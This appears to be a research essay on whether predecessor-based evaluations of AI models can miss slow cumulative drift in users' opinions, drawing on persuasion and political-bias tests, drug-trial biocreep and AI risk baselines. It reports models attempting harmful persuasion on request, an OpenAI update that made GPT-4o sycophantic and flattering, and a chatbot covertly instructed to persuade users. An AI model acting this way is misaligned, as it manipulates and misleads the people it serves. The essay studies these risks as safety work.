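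Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, think this is what happened. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out that the average odds of belief change in Google's chart roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, while some error bars span almost the whole chart. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more persuasive and that Google had too few participants to establish it.

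Their reading of the averages is reasonable, and a doubling would be a large change for one release. But the error bars are so wide that there may have been no change, so the experiment isn't strong evidence for either "more persuasive" or "about the same". The increase in manipulative cues doesn't resolve this, because such cues predicted persuasion poorly in the later study by Akbulut and colleagues.

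That study was far larger, with 10,101 participants in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after reading the cards or having at least five exchanges with the model. Afterwards they could make two commitments related to their final view, one in principle and one with money.

The study tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it provides no evidence on how that model compares with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it provides much better evidence on how it compares with written arguments. It also gives a reason for caution about the earlier comparison of the two Gemini models, which used only people in the UK. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries and warn that results from one region may not apply in another.

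### Gemini reports in 2026

Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for testing its models for harmful manipulation. Its later reports do not all use the same comparison.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model's largest odds ratio for belief change, compared with a non-AI baseline, was 3.6, the same as for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 percent of the people in a baseline group changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 percent did so after talking to the model. Giving the number is more informative than reporting "no significant difference", because it shows how strong the effect was when it stopped growing. The comparison is still coarse, because two models can have the same largest odds ratio and differ on every other measure.

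Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports that the model has some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in one-on-one conversations, but that its overall effect is below the alert threshold. The manipulation result names no predecessor. Google also used the threshold for its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro. It did not treat similarity to the old model as sufficient evidence of safety in either case.

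By October, Google DeepMind had expanded its coverage of harmful manipulation from about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report to about fifteen in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including a section on testing by outside groups. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

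Google also uses comparison with earlier models to help decide when to repeat the full tests. According to the Google DeepMind report of November 2025, the company assesses the first release of a new frontier model, and assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This saves effort when little has changed, but a version that differs only slightly from the last may be released on the basis of an older assessment. The February card adds a safeguard by describing tests at fixed intervals as well as after a significant jump in capability.

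In its 2026 cards, Google reports content safety scores only as differences between models. These scores measure compliance with Google's rules about harmful material, not effects on opinion. Compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.17 percentage points worse on the main text test and 0.48 points better on the multilingual test, and Google concluded that the two models perform similarly overall. Without a starting level, a reader can't tell whether the main text score worsened from 1 percent to 2.17 percent or from 20 percent to 21.17 percent.

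Readers also cannot get a total by adding the differences from one card to the next, because each difference comes from a different version of the test. Google notes in both cards that it has improved its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Even within one card, the predecessor can vary. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the content-safety table uses Gemini 3.6 Flash as the reference, but its footnote refers to Gemini 3 Flash, and the tests of whether the model can evade oversight use Gemini 3.1 Pro. There can be good reasons for this, such as when the last full test of an ability was on another model. But "compared with the previous model" doesn't fully describe a baseline unless the card names that model.

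Such a comparison can cover a short period. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. These are dates of publication or latest update, so they show the pace of releases only roughly. By these dates, Gemini 3.8 Flash came less than three weeks after its predecessor.

### Tests of the text alone

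Tests of a model's answers are easier to repeat every few weeks, especially when another AI model grades them. Developers have used several kinds. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores ChatGPT's answers for bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both political sides equally well. FAR.AI's test, which Kowal and colleagues repeated on newer models in February 2026, measures how often a model will try to persuade someone of a harmful idea when told to.

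| Test | What it measures | Compared with | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Political bias in answers to about 500 prompts, from 0 to 1 | GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models | 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3; about 30 percent lower for the GPT-5 models |
| Anthropic | Equal treatment of opposing requests in 1,350 pairs of prompts | Other developers' models | 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
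| Kowal and colleagues | Share of requests for harmful persuasion that the model attempts | Earlier models from the same developers | Attempt rates for old and new models |

None of these tests measures a model's effect on opinion. Each measures something different, so a model can improve on one and get worse on another.

### OpenAI's 30 percent

OpenAI wrote questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

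- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent compared with GPT-4o and o3. A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without a starting level, but OpenAI also gives the older models' scores, and a 30 percent cut would bring them to between 0.07 and 0.10.

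That improvement should be judged against the score of the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, rather than against zero, because even those answers did not score zero. If they scored 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the bias that a model could realistically lose, even though the new model's score is only 30 percent lower than the old model's.

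The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that amplified liberal and conservative users' anger equally would score poorly without leaning either way overall, and it might push those users apart. OpenAI did find that charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more strongly than charged conservative ones. But a lower total score doesn't show whether a release moved the answers left or right, which someone would need to know to track a drift in one direction over several releases.

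OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics, so the figure mainly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. The evaluation excludes answers that depend on web search, where the choice of sources could also introduce bias.

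OpenAI built the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. This makes the developer slightly more like the agent with a stated penalty. If training rewards a low score, later models may improve more on the five kinds of bias the test measures than on anything it doesn't.

### Anthropic's comparison with rivals

Anthropic gives a model two requests from opposing sides of the same topic, such as one to argue for Republican healthcare policies and one to argue for Democratic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

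The comparison is with other companies' models available at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent and Grok 4 scored 96, slightly above the two Claude models, while GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. This helps someone choose a chatbot, but it can't show whether Claude has changed. If every developer's models moved together in the same direction, the ranking would stay the same.

In October 2025 OpenAI presented GPT-5 as clearly less biased than its predecessors, and in November Anthropic placed it behind four other models. Both results can be right, because the tests measure different behaviour and a model can improve on its predecessor while still trailing its competitors. The settings may also have affected Anthropic's result. Anthropic ran GPT-5 with little reasoning and without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation),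 but tested its own models with their system prompts.

System prompts also complicate comparisons with a predecessor. Anthropic regularly updates Claude's system prompt and has found that the wording can substantially change the answers. If a developer tests the old model with the old prompt and the new model with a new one, the result combines the effects of both changes. That may be the right comparison for users, who receive the two together, but it doesn't isolate the model's effect. A prompt can also change between releases, when there is no new model to trigger a test.

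Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. The earlier assessments used a manual version of the method, so the automated scores are not a direct continuation of them. Anthropic also warns that results may vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals, which makes a one-point change between releases hard to interpret. Models with similar scores for even-handedness can still differ on other measures. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were one point apart on even-handedness, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent.

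Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so outside researchers can run the same test on an older model and a newer one. But the test measures how fairly a model responds to requests from each side, so a model could pass while persuading users on both sides very effectively.

### FAR.AI's retest of willingness to persuade

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes FAR.AI's test, which uses simulated conversations. The model under test plays the persuader, a second model plays a user with an initial belief, and a third judges whether the persuader's messages contain an attempt to persuade. The topics range from harmless matters of taste to recruitment for terrorism. The test uses no human participants, which is the only ethical option for the worst topics, so it measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it would succeed.

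In an August 2025 study of twelve models, even the most cautious one attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Kowal and colleagues then tested three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on those topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion in 35 percent of cases. Only two of the twelve earlier models, both old and small, had been more compliant than Gemini 3 Pro.

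The prior-model baseline is most useful in cases like this, where a release made something much worse and a comparison with the old model revealed it. Google's outside testers had run about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found a low overall rate of openly harmful responses. The two results may differ because the tests used different requests. Kowal and colleagues note that leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but many comply when asked to persuade someone else to commit it.

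The size of the change, and even its direction, depended on the settings. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was about 90 percent with reasoning set to low and about 25 percent with it set to high. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 35 percent, so someone who used only the high setting for the new model could have reported an improvement. Shortening the prompt mattered less. The rate was still 75 percent without the sentences that described the task as research and urged the model to try as hard as possible.

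The choice of predecessor also mattered. Google had changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to developers several times during the year. Kowal and colleagues found that the attempt rate rose and fell sharply across successive Pro versions, with no overall trend. By contrast, the rate for Google's smaller Flash models fell from near 100 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to a much lower level for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the researchers report a rate for each version, not just the change from the previous one, readers can compare Gemini 3 Pro with any of its predecessors.

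## How small steps add up to a total no one measures

If a developer measured every difference between a new model and its predecessor without error, and published the numbers, anyone could recover the total by adding them up. Let m(k) be the average opinion in a population while model k is in use, and m(0) the average before the first model. For three releases:

[m(1) − m(0)] + [m(2) − m(1)] + [m(3) − m(2)] = m(3) − m(0)

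m(1) and m(2) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It works for any number of releases K, and the differences always add up to m(K) − m(0). Comparing each model with the last therefore hides nothing by itself.

The two m(1) terms cancel only if they are the same number, so both times the developer has to survey the same population, ask the same question and wait equally long before asking it. Model 1 also has no predecessor, so a chain of differences that begins with model 2 leaves out any effect model 1 had. Finally, someone has to add up the differences, which is impossible if the developer publishes only verdicts. Ten verdicts of "no meaningful change" could mean a total rise of ten points, a total fall of ten points or no change.

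### Penalties that add up and tests that don't

An agent with a stepwise penalty loses some reward for every deviation, however small. But a developer who passes any change below a set threshold counts each of those changes as zero, so ten small changes all pass and their recorded total is zero.

The agent's total can be wrong in the other direction. If opinion rises by a point, rises by another and then falls by one, the penalties cover three points of movement although the net change is one point. But they can't cover less than the net change, provided that each action's whole effect shows up in that action's comparison. (The vase dropped from a tall building broke this condition, because it was still intact when the comparison took place.)

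When a model passes the test if its effect on opinion is within a set limit of its predecessor's, each model that passes becomes the reference for the next. The total change can therefore grow without any model failing the test.

### What a limit on each release allows

Let e be the largest shift in opinion that a developer accepts in one release. After K releases, the total shift can reach K × e if each release shifts opinion by the full e in the same direction. With a limit of one point per release, ten releases can move opinion by ten points.

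If the direction of each step is random, most of the movement cancels out. Suppose each release shifts opinion by e, in a direction decided by a coin toss. After K releases, the total shift is zero on average, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from zero, is e × √K. For ten one-point steps, that is about 3.2 points, and the chance that all ten go the same way is 1 in 512.

Real releases might fall between these extremes, with most steps going in the same direction. The table gives the totals for a limit of one point.

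| Releases | All steps in one direction | Six steps in ten in one direction, average total | Random directions, typical distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 2 points | 3.2 points |
| 25 | 25 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 40 | 40 points | 8 points | 6.3 points |

A slight tendency makes little difference at first, because chance moves the total more. But the effect of the tendency grows in proportion to the number of releases, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. With a six-in-ten tendency, the two effects are equal after 25 releases.

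The number of releases therefore matters as much as the size of the limit. A developer with a two-point limit would have to reject a single model that shifted opinion by four points, but could introduce the same shift in four releases of one point each. This can happen unintentionally. If a company moves from yearly to monthly releases, the same limit allows twelve times as much total shift in a year.

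### Why steps might go the same way

For each model's effect on opinion to differ from the last in the same direction, something has to keep changing, such as how far the models lean or how persuasive they are. An inherited lean is not enough on its own. If two models lean equally far to the left and are equally persuasive, the difference between their effects is zero.

Small gains in persuasive ability are one possible source of unmeasured drift. Suppose the slant of a developer's models stays constant while each model argues a little better than its predecessor. Each release will then move opinion further in the same direction than the last one did, but a test of slant alone will show no change.

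Small changes to the signals that developers use in training can also add up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

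Reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase, are part of the explanation. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

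This is good evidence that changes can fail in combination even when each passes on its own. It is weaker evidence for a ratchet, because the changes arrived in one release and the result was obvious within days. A shift of the same size spread over five updates might have been much harder to notice. The episode also suggests how successive updates could shift a model in the same direction. If every round of training rewards users' approval, and users approve of agreement, each round tends to make the model agree with them more.

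A chatbot that agrees more with its users doesn't necessarily change average opinion, though. Suppose half the population rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60. A chatbot that confirms everyone's views might move the first half to 35 and the second to 65. The average stays at 50, so m(k) doesn't change, even though the gap between the two halves has grown from 20 points to 30. To detect this, a developer would have to track the spread of opinion as well as the average.

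Other influences make successive releases less likely to shift in the same direction. When users and journalists complain about a lean, the developer corrects it in the next release, so a step to the left follows a step to the right. But this only helps with leans that somebody notices. If a developer keeps correcting whatever its tests detect, only the changes they don't detect remain, and if the tests stay the same, those changes may well be similar from one release to the next.

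### How many people it takes

Small steps are also disproportionately expensive to measure. For a yes-or-no question with support near 50 percent, the number of people required in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 / δ²

δ is the difference to be detected, written as a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer at 50 percent support, the 2 is there because both groups contribute error, and 2.8 is the number of standard errors that gives the usual 80 percent power.

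Detecting one point takes 39,200 people per group. Detecting ten points takes 392, because a difference ten times as large requires only a hundredth as many people. Ten separate comparisons with enough power to detect a one-point step would involve 784,000 participants. A single comparison between the start and the end of the chain, if someone could arrange it, would need 784. (The figure of about 37,000 people in total for the covert persuasion experiment is lower because that experiment's estimates were more precise than this formula assumes.)

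Suppose the developer settles for 5,000 people per group, still a large experiment by current standards. The standard error of each comparison is then one point. If every release adds a point, each comparison has about a 17 percent chance of finding a significant difference, and the developer has about a five-in-six chance of at least one significant result over ten releases. But even with no drift, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40 percent. One significant result in ten is therefore hard to interpret, and the developer may reasonably treat it as a problem with that particular model.

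Adding up the ten estimates works better. Because the trials are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the sum is √10, or about 3.2 points. A true drift of ten points would be detectable most of the time. But the ten trials involve 100,000 people, while a direct comparison of the first and last states, with 5,000 people in each group, has a standard error of only one point. The sum is less precise because the developer measures each intermediate model twice, on different people. The true value of m(1), for example, cancels in the sum, but the errors in its two estimates do not.

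Noise also loosens the limit, e. If a developer's rule is "no significant difference from the last model", the sample size determines e, and a smaller study makes the rule easier to pass. With 5,000 people per group, a study can reliably detect only shifts of at least 2.8 points. In Google's comparison of two Gemini models, with perhaps 210 people each, the shift had to be at least about 13 points.

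### Drift between identical models

Measuring every step perfectly can still miss all of the drift. Suppose opinion starts at 50 on a 100-point scale. All the models are identical, and each moves opinion one tenth of the way towards 60 in each period. People keep whatever opinion they have reached.

In the first period opinion moves one tenth of the ten-point distance, from 50 to 51. In the second it moves one tenth of the remaining nine points, to 51.9. After n periods it is at

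60 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ

which is about 56.5 after ten periods. At the start of each period the developer randomly assigns half the users to the new model and half to the old one. Both halves begin with the same opinion and move by the same amount, so the difference between them is zero. All ten comparisons read exactly zero, and opinion has moved by 6.5 points.

The telescoping sum seems to rule this out, since ten zeros can't add up to 6.5. But the sum requires each intermediate term to be the same number in both comparisons, and here it isn't. Model 1 leaves opinion at 51 in the first comparison. In the second, where it serves as the old model, its users reach 51.9, because they started from 51 instead of 50. The full account for two releases has an extra term:

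total change = first difference + second difference + (model 1 at the second test − model 1 at the first test)

The last term is the change that occurs while model 1 stays in service. Comparisons with the prior model never include it, and in this example it accounts for all the drift they miss.

Delayed effects end up in the same term. A conversation with model 1 might raise a doubt that changes someone's mind six months later, when model 2 may already be out. People in both groups of the new comparison have already used model 1, so the delayed effect is equal in both and cancels. The same happens when users pass an argument on to friends.

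Comparing chatbot use with no AI use would detect some influence here, but less each period. In the first period, people without a chatbot would stay at 50 while users moved to 51, a current effect of one point. In the tenth, people who stopped using it would stay at 56.1 while those who kept using it moved to 56.5, a current effect of about 0.4. As the cumulative drift approaches its maximum of ten points, the current effect approaches zero. A developer who tested only the tenth model might conclude that chatbots barely influence opinion.

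The example depends on people keeping their new opinions. If they returned to 50 soon after each conversation, the drift at any time would be close to the current model's effect.

### Drugs that are each slightly worse than the last

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for more than twenty years. When an effective drug exists, giving patients with a serious illness a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug if it is easier to take or has fewer side effects. A non-inferiority trial tests whether any loss of effectiveness is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

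D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, describe the test. Let C be the success rate with the existing drug (the control), T the rate with the new drug (the treatment) and M the margin. The researchers calculate a confidence interval for C − T, and the new drug passes only if the whole interval lies below M. This reverses the burden of proof in the "no significant difference" rule. A small trial has a wide interval, so the new drug will probably fail. With 210 people per group, a standard error of 4.9 points and a margin of two points, the new drug's success rate in the trial would have to be about 7.6 points higher than the existing drug's to pass.

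A margin still permits a loss. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A but passes and becomes the standard treatment, drug C only has to be almost as good as B. After several rounds, doctors might be prescribing something no better than a placebo. D'Agostino and colleagues discuss the fear of this decline, known as "biocreep". They also show why the latest comparison can't reveal it. Two drugs with similar success rates may both work or both be useless, and without a placebo group the results look the same.

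Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. Each simulated series began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo, in which patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed. A new drug passed if the researchers could be confident that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect against the placebo. They estimated that effect by adding up both the results and their uncertainty along the chain, as in the telescoping sum.

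When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, biocreep was rare. In many settings no series approved an ineffective drug, and in the worst setting 6 percent did. Three changes made it much more common:

- In one version of the simulation, the share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fell from 95 percent in the first trial to 45 percent in the last. Up to 16.3 percent of series then approved an ineffective drug. Larger trials helped less than before, and the figure could still reach 10.2 percent.
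- When the researchers ignored the uncertainty in the standard drug's estimated effect, up to 48 percent of series approved an ineffective drug and up to 36 percent approved a harmful one.
- In one setting, new drugs came from a fixed pool and no series approved an ineffective drug. When each new drug instead tended to be slightly worse than the current standard, 23 percent of series did, even with the uncertainty handled correctly.

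The last result is the medical version of steps that share a direction. The first concerns the constancy assumption, that the old drug's advantage over a placebo is the same now as in the original trial. D'Agostino and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and it is hard to defend for opinion. Earlier drug trials have usually not affected the patients a new trial recruits, but earlier chatbots may already have changed the opinions of the people a chatbot trial recruits. In the example with identical models, the effect compared with no AI still fell from 1 point to 0.4. So the finding that biocreep is rare when constancy holds is weak evidence that similar drift in opinion would be rare.

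The margins in real trials are often generous. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 non-inferiority trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, the typical success rate with the standard treatment was 82 percent and the typical margin was ten points. They then assumed that 69 percent of the new treatments were worse than the standard, and simulated which ones would pass. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56 percent chance of being worse. This result depends heavily on the assumed 69 percent, which they chose as a moderate scenario and did not observe.

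Medical devices may be a closer match for AI models, because manufacturers release them in generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns of biocreep when researchers test new stents or heart valves only against the previous generation and allow some loss each time. In some of those trials, the margin allowed for a rise of more than half in the rate of bad outcomes.

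Patients in a medical trial sometimes switch to the other group's treatment, which makes the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of participants switch, the chance that a drug that is worse by the full margin will pass can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. People assigned to an old chatbot can easily open a newer one on their phones, and each person who does makes the difference between the models look smaller.

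Some trials of heart drugs leave out a placebo group because withholding an effective drug may kill someone. That reason doesn't apply here, because asking volunteers to go without a chatbot's political advice for a few weeks harms hardly anyone.

### Shifting baselines in AI risk management

Researchers who work on severe risks from AI, such as help with biological weapons, have made the same criticism. Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline can be a world without modern AI or a world with the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen (2025) call these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They argue that with a post-AI baseline, every new model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They also reviewed developers' safety policies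 and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

Later papers compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating up. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, credit the "boiling frog" argument to Alaga and Chen. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, use the same image for small increases in risk that go unnoticed and accumulate. They focus mainly on companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but they also list a company's own previous model among the possible baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls the process "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), so the companies that use marginal risk have acknowledged the problem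 themselves.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but argue that it shouldn't be the only comparison. They object most strongly when a developer justifies publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) by comparing the model with the developer's previous open release. They call that "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

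Raman and colleagues warn that risk could grow exponentially if existing models serve as the baseline. Whether it does depends on how the developer states the limit. A limit of one point per release allows a total rise of ten points after ten releases. A limit of 10 percent above the previous level allows the total to reach about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and nearly 7 times after twenty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a different reason: a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier systems.

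Some safety rules use a moving reference without creating this problem. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the principle permits no loss of safety, the standard cannot decline if measurements are accurate. This works because everyone agrees that fewer accidents are better. People don't agree on which way opinion on a contested policy should move, and a rule that allowed shifts only to the left or only to the right would create the drift it was meant to prevent.

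The usual defence of a post-AI baseline is also weaker for opinion than for weapons. If a criminal can already get dangerous instructions from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little danger. But persuasion depends on how many people talk to a model and for how long. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about bad health advice, where harm probably grows with the number of users even if every model is equally risky.

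Rules that require companies to report incidents are also poorly suited to slow shifts in opinion. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that such harm may develop without any single event that reveals the overall process. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists cumulative manipulation among the "standing conditions", which affect many people mildly and have no clear beginning. A permanent alarm about such a condition would become meaningless, but ignoring the condition would leave the harm unseen. The paper suggests raising the alarm when the rate or severity of harm changes abnormally, much as financial firms escalate when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. This would detect a sudden jump in opinion, but it would miss a shift of one point with every release, because the rate would be steady.

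### A possible ratchet and an observed one

None of this shows that AI models have moved anyone's opinions by ten points. Small permitted steps can add up to a large total or to nothing, and slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation because people often describe a bad outcome without showing that anything is moving toward it. Opinion would drift far only if successive models kept pushing it in the same direction, people kept the opinions they formed, and developers and critics failed to notice the drift or chose not to act on it.

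Medicine is again the best comparison, because researchers there have looked for the decline. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) selected 74 completed non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007 and found results for 63 of them. On average, the new treatments were slightly better than the old ones, and Beryl and Vach concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average". The rules would have allowed treatments to get mostly worse at each step, but they didn't, because drug companies try to make better drugs. Some chains of successive treatments may still have declined despite the average, and Beryl and Vach warned that treatments worse than the standard could win approval.

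AI developers also try to improve their models, but greater accuracy or helpfulness doesn't determine how users' political opinions change. A better model might correct false beliefs and move opinion for good reasons, or argue more effectively for whatever its training happened to favour. The medical result therefore shows that a ratchet can exist in the rules without operating in practice, but not whether one operates with chatbots.

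A clean record of comparisons with prior models also cannot show whether opinion has drifted overall. If each comparison had 210 people per group, the sum of ten results would have a standard error of about 15 points, so the record would look much the same whether opinion had drifted by ten points or had not moved.

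## Evidence on whether effects on opinion accumulate

Cumulative drift can become large only if people encounter the influence in ordinary use, the effect lasts, and successive models shift opinion in broadly the same direction. Evidence exists on all three conditions, but mostly from separate studies. Almost all the evidence on direction concerns what models write rather than what their users believe.

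### How often people meet the influence

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39 percent of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics at least rarely. But political conversations are a small share of chatbot use. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections, 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

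The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much this limits a chatbot that tries to persuade people. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a chatbot built for the study. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 1,422 people to a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, 1,106 to the unmodified chatbot, and 632 to the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

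The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and make its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end. Over the eight weeks, each person in the covert group had on average about two conversations that mentioned basic income. These conversations typically contained 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

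### What eight weeks of covert persuasion changed

The covert group shifted by 0.034 standard deviations (standard error 0.018), about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation.

Low exposure explains only part of this gap. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people who actually received the chatbot's argument, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also compared people by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations would have offered. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the covert chatbot was no more effective at persuading them. Passing remarks in conversations about something else seem to persuade people only weakly, even when they are more frequent.

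By the usual rule of 2.8 standard errors, the smallest effect a study like this can reliably detect is about 0.05 standard deviations. The study's one-sided test, which looks for movement only in the intended direction, lowers this to about 0.045. The covert effect was smaller than either threshold. If the true effect is 0.034, an identical experiment would detect it about 60 percent of the time.

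This experiment compared a chatbot instructed to persuade with one that was not. Two successive releases of an ordinary chatbot will probably differ by less on any one policy. If their effects differed by 0.01 standard deviations, a developer using the same method would need about 64,000 people to detect the difference, 25 times as many as completed this experiment. Ten such differences in the same direction would add up to 0.1 standard deviations. That is twice the smallest difference this experiment could detect, but it would probably have missed every one of the ten.

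The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether the effect grows over time. Participants answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys, and the estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend. But an effect that grew steadily to 0.034 over eight weeks would rise by only about 0.004 a week, and the standard error of each weekly estimate was 0.017 to 0.020. The surveys therefore rule out rapid growth but not growth this slow. Steady growth at that rate would produce a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations in a year, while an effect that faded as fast as the chatbot renewed it would stay near 0.034.

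Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people covertly and effectively through a chatbot's instructions alone. Participants whose chatbot had such instructions were more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

That conclusion is well supported for the case they tested, which was one policy and one deliberate instruction. An unplanned slant could reach people far more often, because it might affect answers about crime, history, schools and taxes, not just conversations where a particular policy can be brought up. It might also be weaker in each answer, since the model hasn't been instructed to argue for a position. Velez and colleagues point out that a slant across many topics would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

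The experiment also gave each participant arguments against their existing view, so it pushed some towards basic income and others away from it. A model with a consistent slant would push everyone the same way, including people who already agree with it, for whom the experiment provides no estimate.

### How long the effects last

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the covert effect lasted. There is a hint that it faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days, and 0.034 among all respondents. But people who talk to a chatbot about money the day before a survey may differ from other users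 in other ways, so recency may not explain the larger effect.

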